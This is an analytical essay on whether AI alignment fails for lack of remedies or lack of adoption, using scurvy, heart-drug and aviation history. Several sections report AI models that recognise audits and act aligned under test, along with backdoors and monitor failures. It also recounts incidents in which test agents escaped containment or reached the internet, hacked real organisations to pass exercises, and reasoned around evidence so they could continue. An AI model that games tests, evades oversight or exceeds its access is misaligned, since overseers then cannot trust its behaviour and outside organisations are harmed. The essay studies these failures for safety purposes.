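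An error that can go in either direction still weakens the test. Suppose an auditor thinks a new model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the audit 95% of the time. If a misaligned model passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned from 50% to about 83%. If a misaligned model can recognise the audit and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only about 51%. The model might be aligned in both cases, but in the second the pass gives the auditor little reason to believe it. Since r depends on people recognising a remedy as well as finding one, evaluation awareness can lower r even if the alignment methods work.

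Researchers are trying to make the tests harder for models to recognise. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from a transcript of a real coding session, because auditors that invent a whole setting tend to leave inconsistencies in it. OpenAI replays real conversations with the names removed, but its simulated tools can still reveal the test, according to Infobae. Newer models may also recognise tests that earlier ones did not.

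Another check is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Infobae reports that in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the share of cases in which the six models wrote in their chain of thought that they were being tested ranged from 57.0% to 83.7% for test cases, but only from 4.6% to 23.5% for cases from real use. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that it "cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it."

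### Failures that several methods share

If no single method is reliable, a developer might combine several. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. But if they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance of total failure is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

One paper compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies train models now: rewarding answers that people prefer, rewarding answers that another AI prefers, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These three share almost all their weaknesses. Each could fail if capabilities jumped, or if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour. Each also depends on checking an answer being easier than producing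 it. A company that uses all three may therefore have less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses.

Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and lies should be easier to expose because the opponent has a reason to point them out. Representation engineering involves finding and adjusting patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai think the two together might cover nearly all seven conditions. But they knew of no leading general-purpose model trained through debate, and it is unclear whether the two can be combined in practice.

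The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table also carry the highest alignment tax. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. The other relies on people to break every difficult task into simpler ones. A breakthrough in either might raise r, because companies would have a better remedy, but lower a, because they would have a stronger reason not to use it.

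Dung and Mai acknowledge that their analysis is theoretical. Their ticks and crosses are their own judgements of how techniques would fare in conditions that mostly haven't arisen yet. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch what training misses. But the worry about shared failures has some experimental support. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and others planted a backdoor in a model, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Three standard training methods, applied together, could not reliably remove it.

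Dung and Mai also quote the International AI Safety Report 2025, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report found progress in making models safer but concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs." It came out in January 2025, before the improvements Leike describes, so it does not assess current models.

### Learning from one model to the next

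AI developers have an advantage over NASA's engineers, who had flown the shuttle only 24 times before Challenger was lost. A company can run thousands of audits on a model, change its training and run them again, and when it misses a fault, it can usually correct the next version. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, has written that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine. He expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build and progress has been smooth.

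If he is right, alignment may not need a verified remedy the way the DC-10 did. Developers could work with imperfect tests, as doctors do, and rely on noticing mistakes while they are small. Proxy measures would be good enough as long as they roughly tracked actual progress and somebody kept updating them.

Proxies tend to become less accurate when people optimise for them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI companies compete on benchmark scores. Keeping the benchmarks private brought scores closer to what users experienced in most cases but widened the gap in a few. The simulation was stylised, and the gap concerned user satisfaction rather than safety, but the result suggests that hiding the test questions, as Chen and colleagues did, may not always be enough.

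Leike also sees limits to iteration. He describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once models are too capable for people to follow what they are doing, developers would be trying to improve a score on a test they could neither inspect nor fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 on one part of it, supervising difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress.

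His plan avoids solving it directly. People need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust, which can then work on aligning superintelligence. Because the model would be at roughly human level, people could still check its work. A commenter under the essay replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes throughout a project. Dung and Mai's arithmetic also applies here, since a thousand automated researchers with a shared blind spot would not provide a thousand independent checks.

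Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, agrees with Leike about present models but is more worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but argues that this has not yet tested the reasons for expecting alignment to be difficult. He borrows a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If training away visible faults is enough, the problem is of steam engine difficulty and he expects us to succeed, but he thinks the evidence so far doesn't rule out a problem as hard as Apollo.

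The misaligned models that researchers have found were easy to catch. They wrote their bad intentions in their chain of thought, and researchers could elicit the behaviour with invented scenarios. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide it better. He is most concerned about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gaining money and influence helps a model score well. A model that came to pursue money and influence for their own sake would have a reason to act aligned during training, and the training could not then correct it. When he wrote, companies had done little training of this kind.

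Trial and error doesn't help much in that situation, because developers can't learn from errors they don't see. Hubinger thinks they would have to "one-shot" alignment, meaning they would design a training process that they trust in advance to produce an aligned model, even though they can't check the result. He suspects that the best evidence for such a process would come from trying it on models with planted flaws, where researchers know the right answer. This is the closest thing alignment has to Thiokol's experiments with cold rubber. But Thiokol could test the same rubber that flew on the shuttle, while researchers would have to assume that planted flaws resemble natural ones. In *AuditBench*, the success rate more than halved between the easiest group of models and the hardest, which differed both in how they had learned the flaw and in how they had been trained not to confess it.

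Hubinger puts more hope in looking inside models, because a capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test without necessarily getting better at not thinking about the test. Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 partly support him, since the company's tools detected awareness of testing from internal activity. *AuditBench* is less encouraging, because such tools did worse than clever prompting and slightly hurt the investigator's results on the models trained more strongly against confessing.

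### What the two positions imply for r

Leike and Hubinger work at the same company, have seen much of the same data and agree that current models are fairly well aligned. They disagree about r mostly because they disagree about whether failures will stay visible long enough for people to learn from them. Neither gives a figure for r, but some published estimates allow a rough comparison.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is at the optimistic end. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. If survival depended entirely on somebody finding a remedy and everyone applying it, both r and a would have to be above 0.9. He may be counting on other ways to survive, so his r could be lower, but he evidently thinks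 present methods can greatly reduce the risk.

Hubinger's estimates are less alarming than his title suggests. In early 2024 he estimated the chances of three ways training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He put accidental selection for a misaligned character at 10–15% and the danger from training on long real-world tasks at 20–25%, and he gives no new figures for these. He has since lowered his estimate for the third, misalignment from learning to predict text, to 1–5%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 29–39%, which would leave r at 0.6 to 0.7. But r should be somewhat lower, because these figures don't cover the difficulty of overseeing systems smarter than people.

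With r at 0.65 and a at 0.6, the three kinds of work are worth about the same in the model. Adding 0.1 to adoption is worth 0.065, adding it to the chance of a halt is worth 0.061, and adding it to r through technical work is worth 0.06. If a is only 0.33, as in the example with five independent developers, a halt is worth 0.079 and adoption 0.065, while technical work falls to 0.033. On those assumptions, somebody could accept much of Hubinger's case that alignment is hard and still conclude that governance should come first, because that conclusion would depend on a low estimate of a and not on alignment being nearly solved.

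Byrnes expects alignment to be much harder for future systems, so he would not accept an *r* of 0.65. If *r* were 0.2, technical work would be worth more than adoption even with *a* at 0.33, though a halt would be worth more than either. Better audits of today's models will not settle his disagreement with the optimists, because both can expect the same results from them.

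## Whether doubt about a remedy makes adoption less likely

If tests cannot settle whether an alignment method works, companies and governments will have to decide whether to use it while experts still disagree. Advocates of governance can argue that institutions that neglect proven fixes will neglect unproven ones even more, because doubt about the benefits adds to their existing reasons to refuse. They can point to airlines, which put off fitting a lock that plainly worked, and to American railroads, which took decades to install automatic brakes.

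The best argument for applying the historical record to AI is that doubt about a remedy makes adoption less likely. If so, the biggest difference between the cases, that misalignment has no verified remedy, strengthens the comparison. But the argument rests on the unstated assumption that doubt adds to the existing causes of neglect and changes nothing else.

Suppose an institution adopts a remedy when its benefit if it works, multiplied by the chance that it works, exceeds its cost. The institution will refuse a remedy that is certain to work if the benefit is 40 and the cost is 50, but it will accept one with the same benefit and a 50% chance of working if the cost is 5. The argument that doubt makes adoption less likely therefore holds for two remedies that differ only in the evidence for them, but automatic train control and a new way of training a language model also differ in price,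 in who profits and in how hard they are to install.

People making this argument can also count the same doubt twice. In the model, *a* is the chance that people apply a verified remedy, while *r* already includes the chance that they recognise it as working. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of finding a working method and, if they do, a 40% chance of showing in time that it works. Then *r* is 0.2, and cutting *a* from 0.6 to 0.3 because the method is doubtful would count that doubt again. Whether the doubt belongs in *r* or *a* matters because, with *a* at 0.6, doubling the chance of recognition would double the chance of success from 0.12 to 0.24, and much of the work needed for that is research on better tests. In practice, one company may accept evidence that another rejects, and then doubt lowers *a* as well.

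### Lemons, malt and limes

The cure for scurvy is the usual example of a remedy that an institution was slow to adopt. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C and used to kill sailors on long voyages without fresh food. In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS Salisbury, compared six treatments. *Who was James Lind, and what exactly did he achieve* (Milne 2012) describes how he chose twelve sick sailors, as similar as he could find, housed them together and gave them the same basic diet. For 14 days, two men got cider, two got dilute sulphuric acid, two got vinegar, two got sea water and two got a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients. The last two got oranges and lemons, which ran out after six days. By then one of these two men was fit for duty, and the other recovered well enough to nurse the rest.

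Lind published the result in 1753, and the Royal Navy ordered a general issue of lemon juice in 1795. Victorian writers used the 42-year gap as an example of official sluggishness, and Milne traces many modern misconceptions about Lind to an 1893 biographical dictionary that told the story this way.

The evidence for citrus juice looked weaker at the time than it does now. Lind's account of the trial takes up four pages of a 450-page book and has no heading of its own. He believed that scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion, made worse by foul air and lack of exercise, and Milne found no place where he clearly says that citrus juice cures it. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that the trial seems decisive mainly to readers who already know about vitamin C. There is also some doubt about what happened on the ship, because Sutton (2003) found that its muster roll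 recorded almost no sickness until it returned to Plymouth in June. Sutton suspects that the Navy discouraged officers from reporting illness, which may also have contributed to the neglect of Lind's work.

Lind also recommended the juice in a form that didn't work. Fresh fruit spoiled at sea, so he proposed a concentrate called "rob", made by heating juice close to boiling for several hours. The heat destroyed much of the vitamin C, and people who tried the concentrate reported, correctly, that it didn't help. Ulrich Tröhler, a medical historian, argues in a 2003 commentary for the James Lind Library that the Navy's medical board did not act unreasonably for the first thirty years. Many suggestions about scurvy were coming in, lemon juice was an old idea, and many of the vegetables Lind recommended probably would not have helped.

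Doubt plausibly delayed adoption, which fits the argument, but the same board adopted another remedy that was at least as doubtful. The Irish doctor David Macbride was promoting wort, a malt infusion that was cheap and easy to store. Trials on two voyages around the world had found no considerable effect, and Lind gave it to 130 patients but took no position on whether it worked. Then James Cook lost only one of 118 men to disease on a voyage of more than three years, and he praised the malt. Tröhler attributes the low death toll to Cook's leadership and his chances to take on fresh vegetables. The Navy nevertheless issued malt during the American War of Independence, along with sauerkraut and dried soup, and dismissed the lemon concentrate as ineffective and too expensive. Malt's low price and famous champion mattered more than the quality of the evidence.

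Naval doctors began to count cases systematically during that war. One of them, Gilbert Blane, asked for a daily ration of lemon juice. Hektoen International reports that the Admiralty refused because it did not find Lind's evidence persuasive and thought lemons "too expensive". In 1793 a fleet carrying lemon juice preserved in alcohol reached Madras without scurvy after 19 weeks at sea. Two years later Blane, by then a member of the medical board, secured the ration. The Navy's hospital at Haslar received only two scurvy patients in the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars.

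The delay was two years rather than 42 if one counts from the Madras voyage. That may be too generous to the Admiralty, since a fleet that followed Blane's advice in the West Indies had already gone six months in 1781 and 1782 without a death from scurvy. A critic could reasonably blame officials for the last 13 years of delay, but it is much harder to blame them for all 42.

In the 1860s the Navy unknowingly weakened its scurvy remedy by replacing Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. According to BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge*, limes seemed a good choice because people thought the acid prevented scurvy, but limes contain much less vitamin C. People also didn't know that both juices lose their power in storage, which the BBC's *James Lind* gives as a reason why outbreaks had continued after 1795. Steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, which hid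 the problem until the crews of the Alert and the Discovery went to the Arctic in 1875. They drank lime juice every day but still suffered badly from scurvy.

Some doctors concluded that the juice had never worked. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an editorial in a medical journal, asked whether it was "a mere fetich" and leaned towards the theory that tainted food caused the disease. It cited an experiment in which monkeys stayed well on meat from freshly opened tins but fell ill on meat from tins that had been open for days. A third group ate the stale meat with a daily apple or banana and had a milder illness. The editorial took this as further support for the tainted-food theory, but it could equally mean that the fruit helped.

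Nobody in this episode refused a remedy or broke a rule. The Navy knew that citrus juice worked but not why, so it couldn't tell a good substitute from a bad one. An AI company could make the same mistake with a training method that reduces bad behaviour for reasons nobody understands. If the company moved to a new kind of model or to cheaper training data, it could keep following the procedure after losing the part that made it work. It would need a test hard enough to reveal the loss, as the Arctic voyage did for lime juice.

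### Heart drugs that raised the death rate

Medicine also has a well-documented case of institutions adopting a remedy too quickly. Many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, companies were selling drugs that suppressed the extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts that doctors prescribed them widely, believing the drugs would save lives. No trial had shown that they did.

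The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested that belief. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*. They had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms from them. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the trial's two stages. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and recorded the heartbeat to see whether the extra beats went away. This worked for 1,727 of 2,309 patients. The investigators then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo and followed them for ten months on average.

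| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from any cause, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. The final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991) works out to about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. All of these patients had passed the first stage, so the drugs had affected their heartbeat as doctors intended. Moricizine later gave similar results. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) also describes a trial of d-sotalol, which acts on the heart differently. Its investigators stopped early too, after 5.0% of patients on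 the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

The number of extra heartbeats was a surrogate endpoint, which doctors measured because it seemed to predict survival and was quicker to observe. Audit scores are surrogate endpoints in alignment. A training method that improves them has passed a test comparable to the first stage of the heart trial, but there is no equivalent of the second stage for superintelligence.

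Doubts about these drugs before the trial did little to slow their adoption. Leefmann relies on the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how the American regulator came to accept the surrogate. Regulators and drug companies organised a conference on what evidence approval should require. The cardiologist who led it had company support, most of the speakers favoured the companies' position, and he cut off critical discussion. Companies then published the same favourable studies several times and paid for seminars for doctors. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. Leefmann calls the result manufactured certainty, an impression of agreement on a question that experts still disputed. He assumes Holman's account is correct for the sake of argument instead of checking it, so the details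 depend on one reconstruction. But nobody disputes that the drugs were widely used before 1989, which is enough to show that doubt does not always discourage adoption.

### When refusing a remedy is reasonable

If a hospital had declined to use these drugs in 1986 and then lost a heart patient to sudden death, an inquiry the following year might well have listed them as a known, available measure that the hospital had failed to adopt. Three years later the same decision would have looked wise, although the hospital had learned nothing in between. Failing to adopt a remedy is an institutional failure only relative to the evidence available at the time. By that standard, McDonnell Douglas and the FAA did badly over the cargo door, because anyone could reproduce the fault and see that the new lock prevented it. The Navy's medical board did fairly well when it turned down a proposal for fruit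 juice in 1754.

A developer can be right to refuse a remedy that will probably work. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a new technique has a 60% chance of halving that risk and a 40% chance of doubling it. The expected risk with the technique is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%, so the developer is slightly better off without it. An alignment technique could raise the risk by teaching a model to pass audits without changing its goals, because the developer would then release a system it would otherwise have held back.

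A developer that rejects a doubtful technique still has to decide what to do about the hazard. Unlike heart patients, who could not postpone their illness, it can postpone a release. Doubt about a remedy is also a reason to delay the system that the remedy was meant to make safe, unless objectors must first prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to before the Challenger launch. A developer that uses doubt to justify both skipping the remedy and releasing the system is applying two different standards of proof.

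Institutions can also be too cautious. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* criticizes medical guidelines for extending the warning after the trial to a related drug and to patients with other kinds of heart disease, without data on either. Doctors rejected related treatments on too little evidence, just as they had adopted the original one.

### The alignment tax and three kinds of non-adoption

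Whether AI companies would use a doubtful method depends a good deal on the alignment tax. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax and reducing it. Developers might accept it through individual persuasion or a collective agreement. Reducing it means making existing AI methods easier to align or advancing methods that are already easy to align. Both approaches have precedents. Congress made the railroads pay for positive train control, and automated tools made the Year 2000 repairs much cheaper.

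Buck Shlegeris, then chief technology officer of Redwood Research, applied similar reasoning to AI companies while answering readers' questions in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021). One reader asked what would have gone wrong if, by 2035, Redwood had built tools that made leading models far less dangerous with almost no loss in performance, but too few of the richest companies used them.

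Shlegeris answered with a simple model in which a company builds aligned systems if the pressure on it to use reliable techniques exceeds the inconvenience of using them. The pressure can come from its leaders, employees, investors, regulators and customers. A technique can be inconvenient even if it doesn't reduce performance. It might be complicated, or require engineers to rewrite their software in an unfamiliar programming language. It might also depend on work the company is bad at, such as managing many human raters, or on independent critics whom managers would have to take seriously.

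He then separated three ways in which a good technique could go unused:

- The company didn't care, and there was hardly any pressure on it. Shlegeris would be "kind of surprised" by this, because he thinks a determined effort could persuade basically all existing companies to take fairly easy steps.
- The company cared somewhat but found the technique too inconvenient. He thinks much of the point of applied alignment research is to make this less likely, by trying techniques out in miniature and training people who can help companies use them.
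- The technique was not competitive, meaning that a company using it would fall behind its rivals. Even strong pressure might not be enough, although sufficiently strong pressure could in principle make the whole world use it.

Doubt matters most in the second case, because a half-willing company can easily postpone an awkward change if its own researchers disagree about whether it helps. A company that doesn't care would ignore even a proven technique, and one that would lose its market by adopting a technique may refuse however good the evidence is. The "even more so" argument is therefore right about half-willing companies. The work Shlegeris recommends would reduce both the awkwardness and the doubt, since engineers who try a technique on today's models learn how to use it and whether it works. He suggested repeating the exercise every year on the most capable systems, like a fire drill.

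Shlegeris guessed that "maybe 30%" of the risk of an AI accident comes from situations in which people more or less solve alignment in time but the relevant companies don't use the solution. That supports the weak conclusion, but the other 70% or so comes from situations where nobody has a good enough solution. These shares do not show which kind of work to do next. He also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 25%. If all of that came from accidents and a halt were impossible, unused solutions would account for 7.5 percentage points and missing ones for 17.5. In the model, *r* would be about 0.83 and *a* about 0.91. Adding 0.05 to *r* would then gain 0.045, nearly the same as the 0.041 gained by adding 0.05 to *a*. These were quick guesses from 2021. When a reader asked how important governance was and whether any historical examples informed his view,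 he replied that he didn't have a good answer.

### How AI companies differ from past adopters

Some features of the AI industry should make adoption easier than it was for railroads. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so a regulator or a persuasive researcher has only those few to reach. A company that has trained a safer model can also easily run identical copies of it, whereas mechanics had to fit a new lock to each DC-10 separately.

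A good alignment method may also make money, because customers do not want an assistant that lies about its work or deletes their files. A company's board or government may also block the release of a system that nobody can show to be safe. Doubt about alignment would then reduce the company's sales and give it a reason to pay for better methods and better evidence. Training on human preferences spread partly because it made language models more useful, even though researchers knew it might fail in more capable systems. It is cheap and popular despite these doubts, much as malt was when it was used against scurvy.

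Companies have the strongest commercial incentive to fix faults that customers notice. They have much less incentive to adopt a method that guards against a model hiding its aims, because a model that hides them well gives satisfactory service until it acts on them. Companies also benefit commercially from convincing people that their systems are safe, whether or not that is true. The heart drugs show how well a product can sell when a measure looks good and experts have not settled the question.

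Racing discourages adoption more directly. If a leading company is two to nine months ahead of its rivals, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, a method that adds three months to development could use up the whole lead. Doubt about the method then has a larger effect than it would in a slower industry, because the delay is certain and immediate while the benefit is disputed. A company may also keep a commercially valuable alignment method secret. Competitors then can't adopt it and outsiders can't test it, so it may never become a verified remedy.

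The advantages of having few developers and easy copying may not last. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will be able to build dangerous systems that only a few can build today, and each of them will have to make the right decision. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, people can copy a version with the safeguards removed as easily as the original.

Compliance that exists only on paper would be harder to detect in AI than it was in aviation. Investigators could check the false records for the Turkish Airlines DC-10 by looking at its door. A finished AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether the company used a particular method in training or how thoroughly. An inspector would need the training records, access to the staff and the ability to run tests the company had not prepared for. Without these, companies might respond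 to a rule requiring a doubtful method by using its cheapest version and reporting that they had complied. That version might not work, just as daily lime juice did not prevent scurvy among the sailors on the Alert and the Discovery.

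## Known AI safety measures that were not applied

People with access can check whether a company filtered its training data, cut a test off from the internet or had someone watching the logs, even though nobody can yet inspect a model and certify that it is aligned. Checking measures like these shows us directly how well AI companies apply what they already know, so we don't have to infer it from airlines or the Royal Navy.

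### Two passages in the Singapore Consensus

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes, met to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, says that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", such as better instructions to the model, extra training, red-teaming and monitoring (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It adds that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them, and cautions against assuming that science is the main bottleneck to managing AI risks.

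This comes closest to an expert endorsement of the strong conclusion, but it is less independent than it looks because Casper was one of the three lead writers. Its wording also varies, from "many" incidents in the summary to "some" in the main text, where existing methods "likely" could have prevented them. One well-known incident, the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, fits the claim only loosely. Casper counts it as preventable, but Bengio and colleagues use it as an example of a fault that a company's tests failed to find.

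They also sort their research priorities by policy area, and the obstacles differ between hazards. On child safety and image-based abuse, they call the science "comparatively mature" and say that the binding constraint is standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. They make no such claim about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. For that hazard, they want tests that still work when a model recognises them, ways to verify the AI systems that now supervise other AI systems, and methods for keeping a model's written reasoning honest. Nobody has reliable versions of these to adopt. A few items on the list, such as secure access for outside testers, are closer to adoption problems.

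Bengio and colleagues say elsewhere that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour, and that guarantees like those for jet engines are not yet practical for the most advanced models. In the model's terms, they treat *r* as high for image abuse and low for loss of control. Their document covers only technical research, so it would probably list open technical problems for any hazard. This scope makes their emphasis on adoption in child safety more striking, and the lack of a similar remark about loss of control less striking. They do not compare what an extra unit of effort would achieve in the two areas.

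### Sexualised images of real people

The harm is already large. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries who said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. They also cite an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large implies a very small starting number, but it also means the tools have spread quickly.

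How much adopting safeguards could achieve depends on who runs the model. When a company runs an image generator on its own computers, it sees every request and can refuse it or check the picture before sending it. Bengio and colleagues report that most closed models from reputable developers refuse to undress people, and they partly blame the growth in abuse on commercial providers without effective safeguards. Grok, which undressed people in photographs on request, is the clearest case of governance being the bottleneck, because its competitors were already using the safeguard it lacked.

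Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to protect. Users can retrain them to stop refusing, and nobody else sees the requests. Developers can remove sexual material from the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2, so that the model never learns to produce it. Bengio and colleagues consider data filtering the hardest safeguard to remove later. Their best evidence is about biological hazards, not sexual material. Filtering out text on those hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. They say nobody yet understands which other abilities this would work for.

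Attempts to remove an ability after training have been less successful. The best methods withstand only several hundred steps of deliberate retraining. So part of what Bengio and colleagues call the "binding constraint" is an unsolved technical problem, even in the area where they call the science mature.

Wider adoption would still help, because a developer can filter its next model now. But it would not recall the models people have already downloaded, and one developer that refuses can supply everybody who wants an unfiltered model. Labels and watermarks on AI-generated pictures have similar limits. Bengio and colleagues say the largest barrier to them is getting companies to agree on standards and build them into their products. But people can also remove a watermark by tampering with the file, and proof that a picture is fake may do little to comfort the person it shows.

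### The OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face

AI companies measure how well their models can hack by giving them exercises in sealed environments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped during such a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for ways to pass exercises they could not solve. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

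OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the message board but decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff removed the access they knew about, rebuilt the affected software and let testing resume. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Agents had re-established the board by 8 July and were running code at Hugging Face three days later. Kroll and colleagues describe knowledge scattered in the same way in older accidents.

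Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June, which is fairly credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

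### Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organisations. Irregular, a company that builds tests for Anthropic, had supplied the exercises. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything.

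In the most elaborate case, Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. Another model stopped on its own when it identified its target as real.

Neither company had properly checked the connection beforehand, and nobody was monitoring these runs as they happened. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office complained that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The actual delay was longer, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

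### Which safeguards would have worked

Both companies later checked which of their safeguards would have made a difference.

| Safeguard | Already in use? | Applied in these tests? | What the later checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT | Yes, for customers | No | Tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold |
| OpenAI: monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Yes, on many training runs and most internal coding | No | Current version would have alerted security more than a day before the breach |
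| OpenAI: sealed test environment | Yes | Yes | Failed, because agents found unknown flaws |
| Anthropic: no internet connection | Yes, in most such tests | No, by mistake | Would have prevented all four incidents |
| Anthropic: filters that block hacking | Yes, on released models | No, on purpose | Would have blocked the three main incidents |
| Anthropic: alignment audits before release | Yes | Yes | Gave no warning of misalignment this severe |
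| Anthropic: new after-the-fact monitor of reasoning | No | No | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

Four of the seven were known measures that would probably have prevented or limited the damage, and that the company involved, OpenAI or Anthropic, already applied to its products but not to its tests. Anthropic's filters against helping people build biological weapons also had a gap in coverage. The company introduced them in May 2025, but they did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has adopted a safeguard while a large part of its work is not covered.

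Some of the safety measures were omitted for a good reason. A hacking test is meant to find out what a model can do, and a filter that blocks hacking would defeat that purpose. Anthropic accepts that removing the filters is safe only if the test is properly contained. The need for an accurate score doesn't explain why nobody verified that the connection was closed or monitored the runs live, since a monitor can watch a model without changing what it can do. These omissions resemble the failure to look through the inspection window on the DC-10's cargo door before take-off.

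OpenAI's result for its monitor is probably too favourable, because it describes what the current version would have caught, and its engineers had used lessons from the incident to improve their monitoring for this kind of behaviour. An alert also prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alert in June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced on the night before the Challenger launch.

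Better adoption would not have helped with the other three safeguards in the table, which failed, or would have failed, even when applied. OpenAI had tested its sealed environment, and Anthropic had audited its models. Anthropic's new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

### The alignment faults behind the incidents

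In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it has since changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and altered the evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, although the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

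In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and it doubts how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

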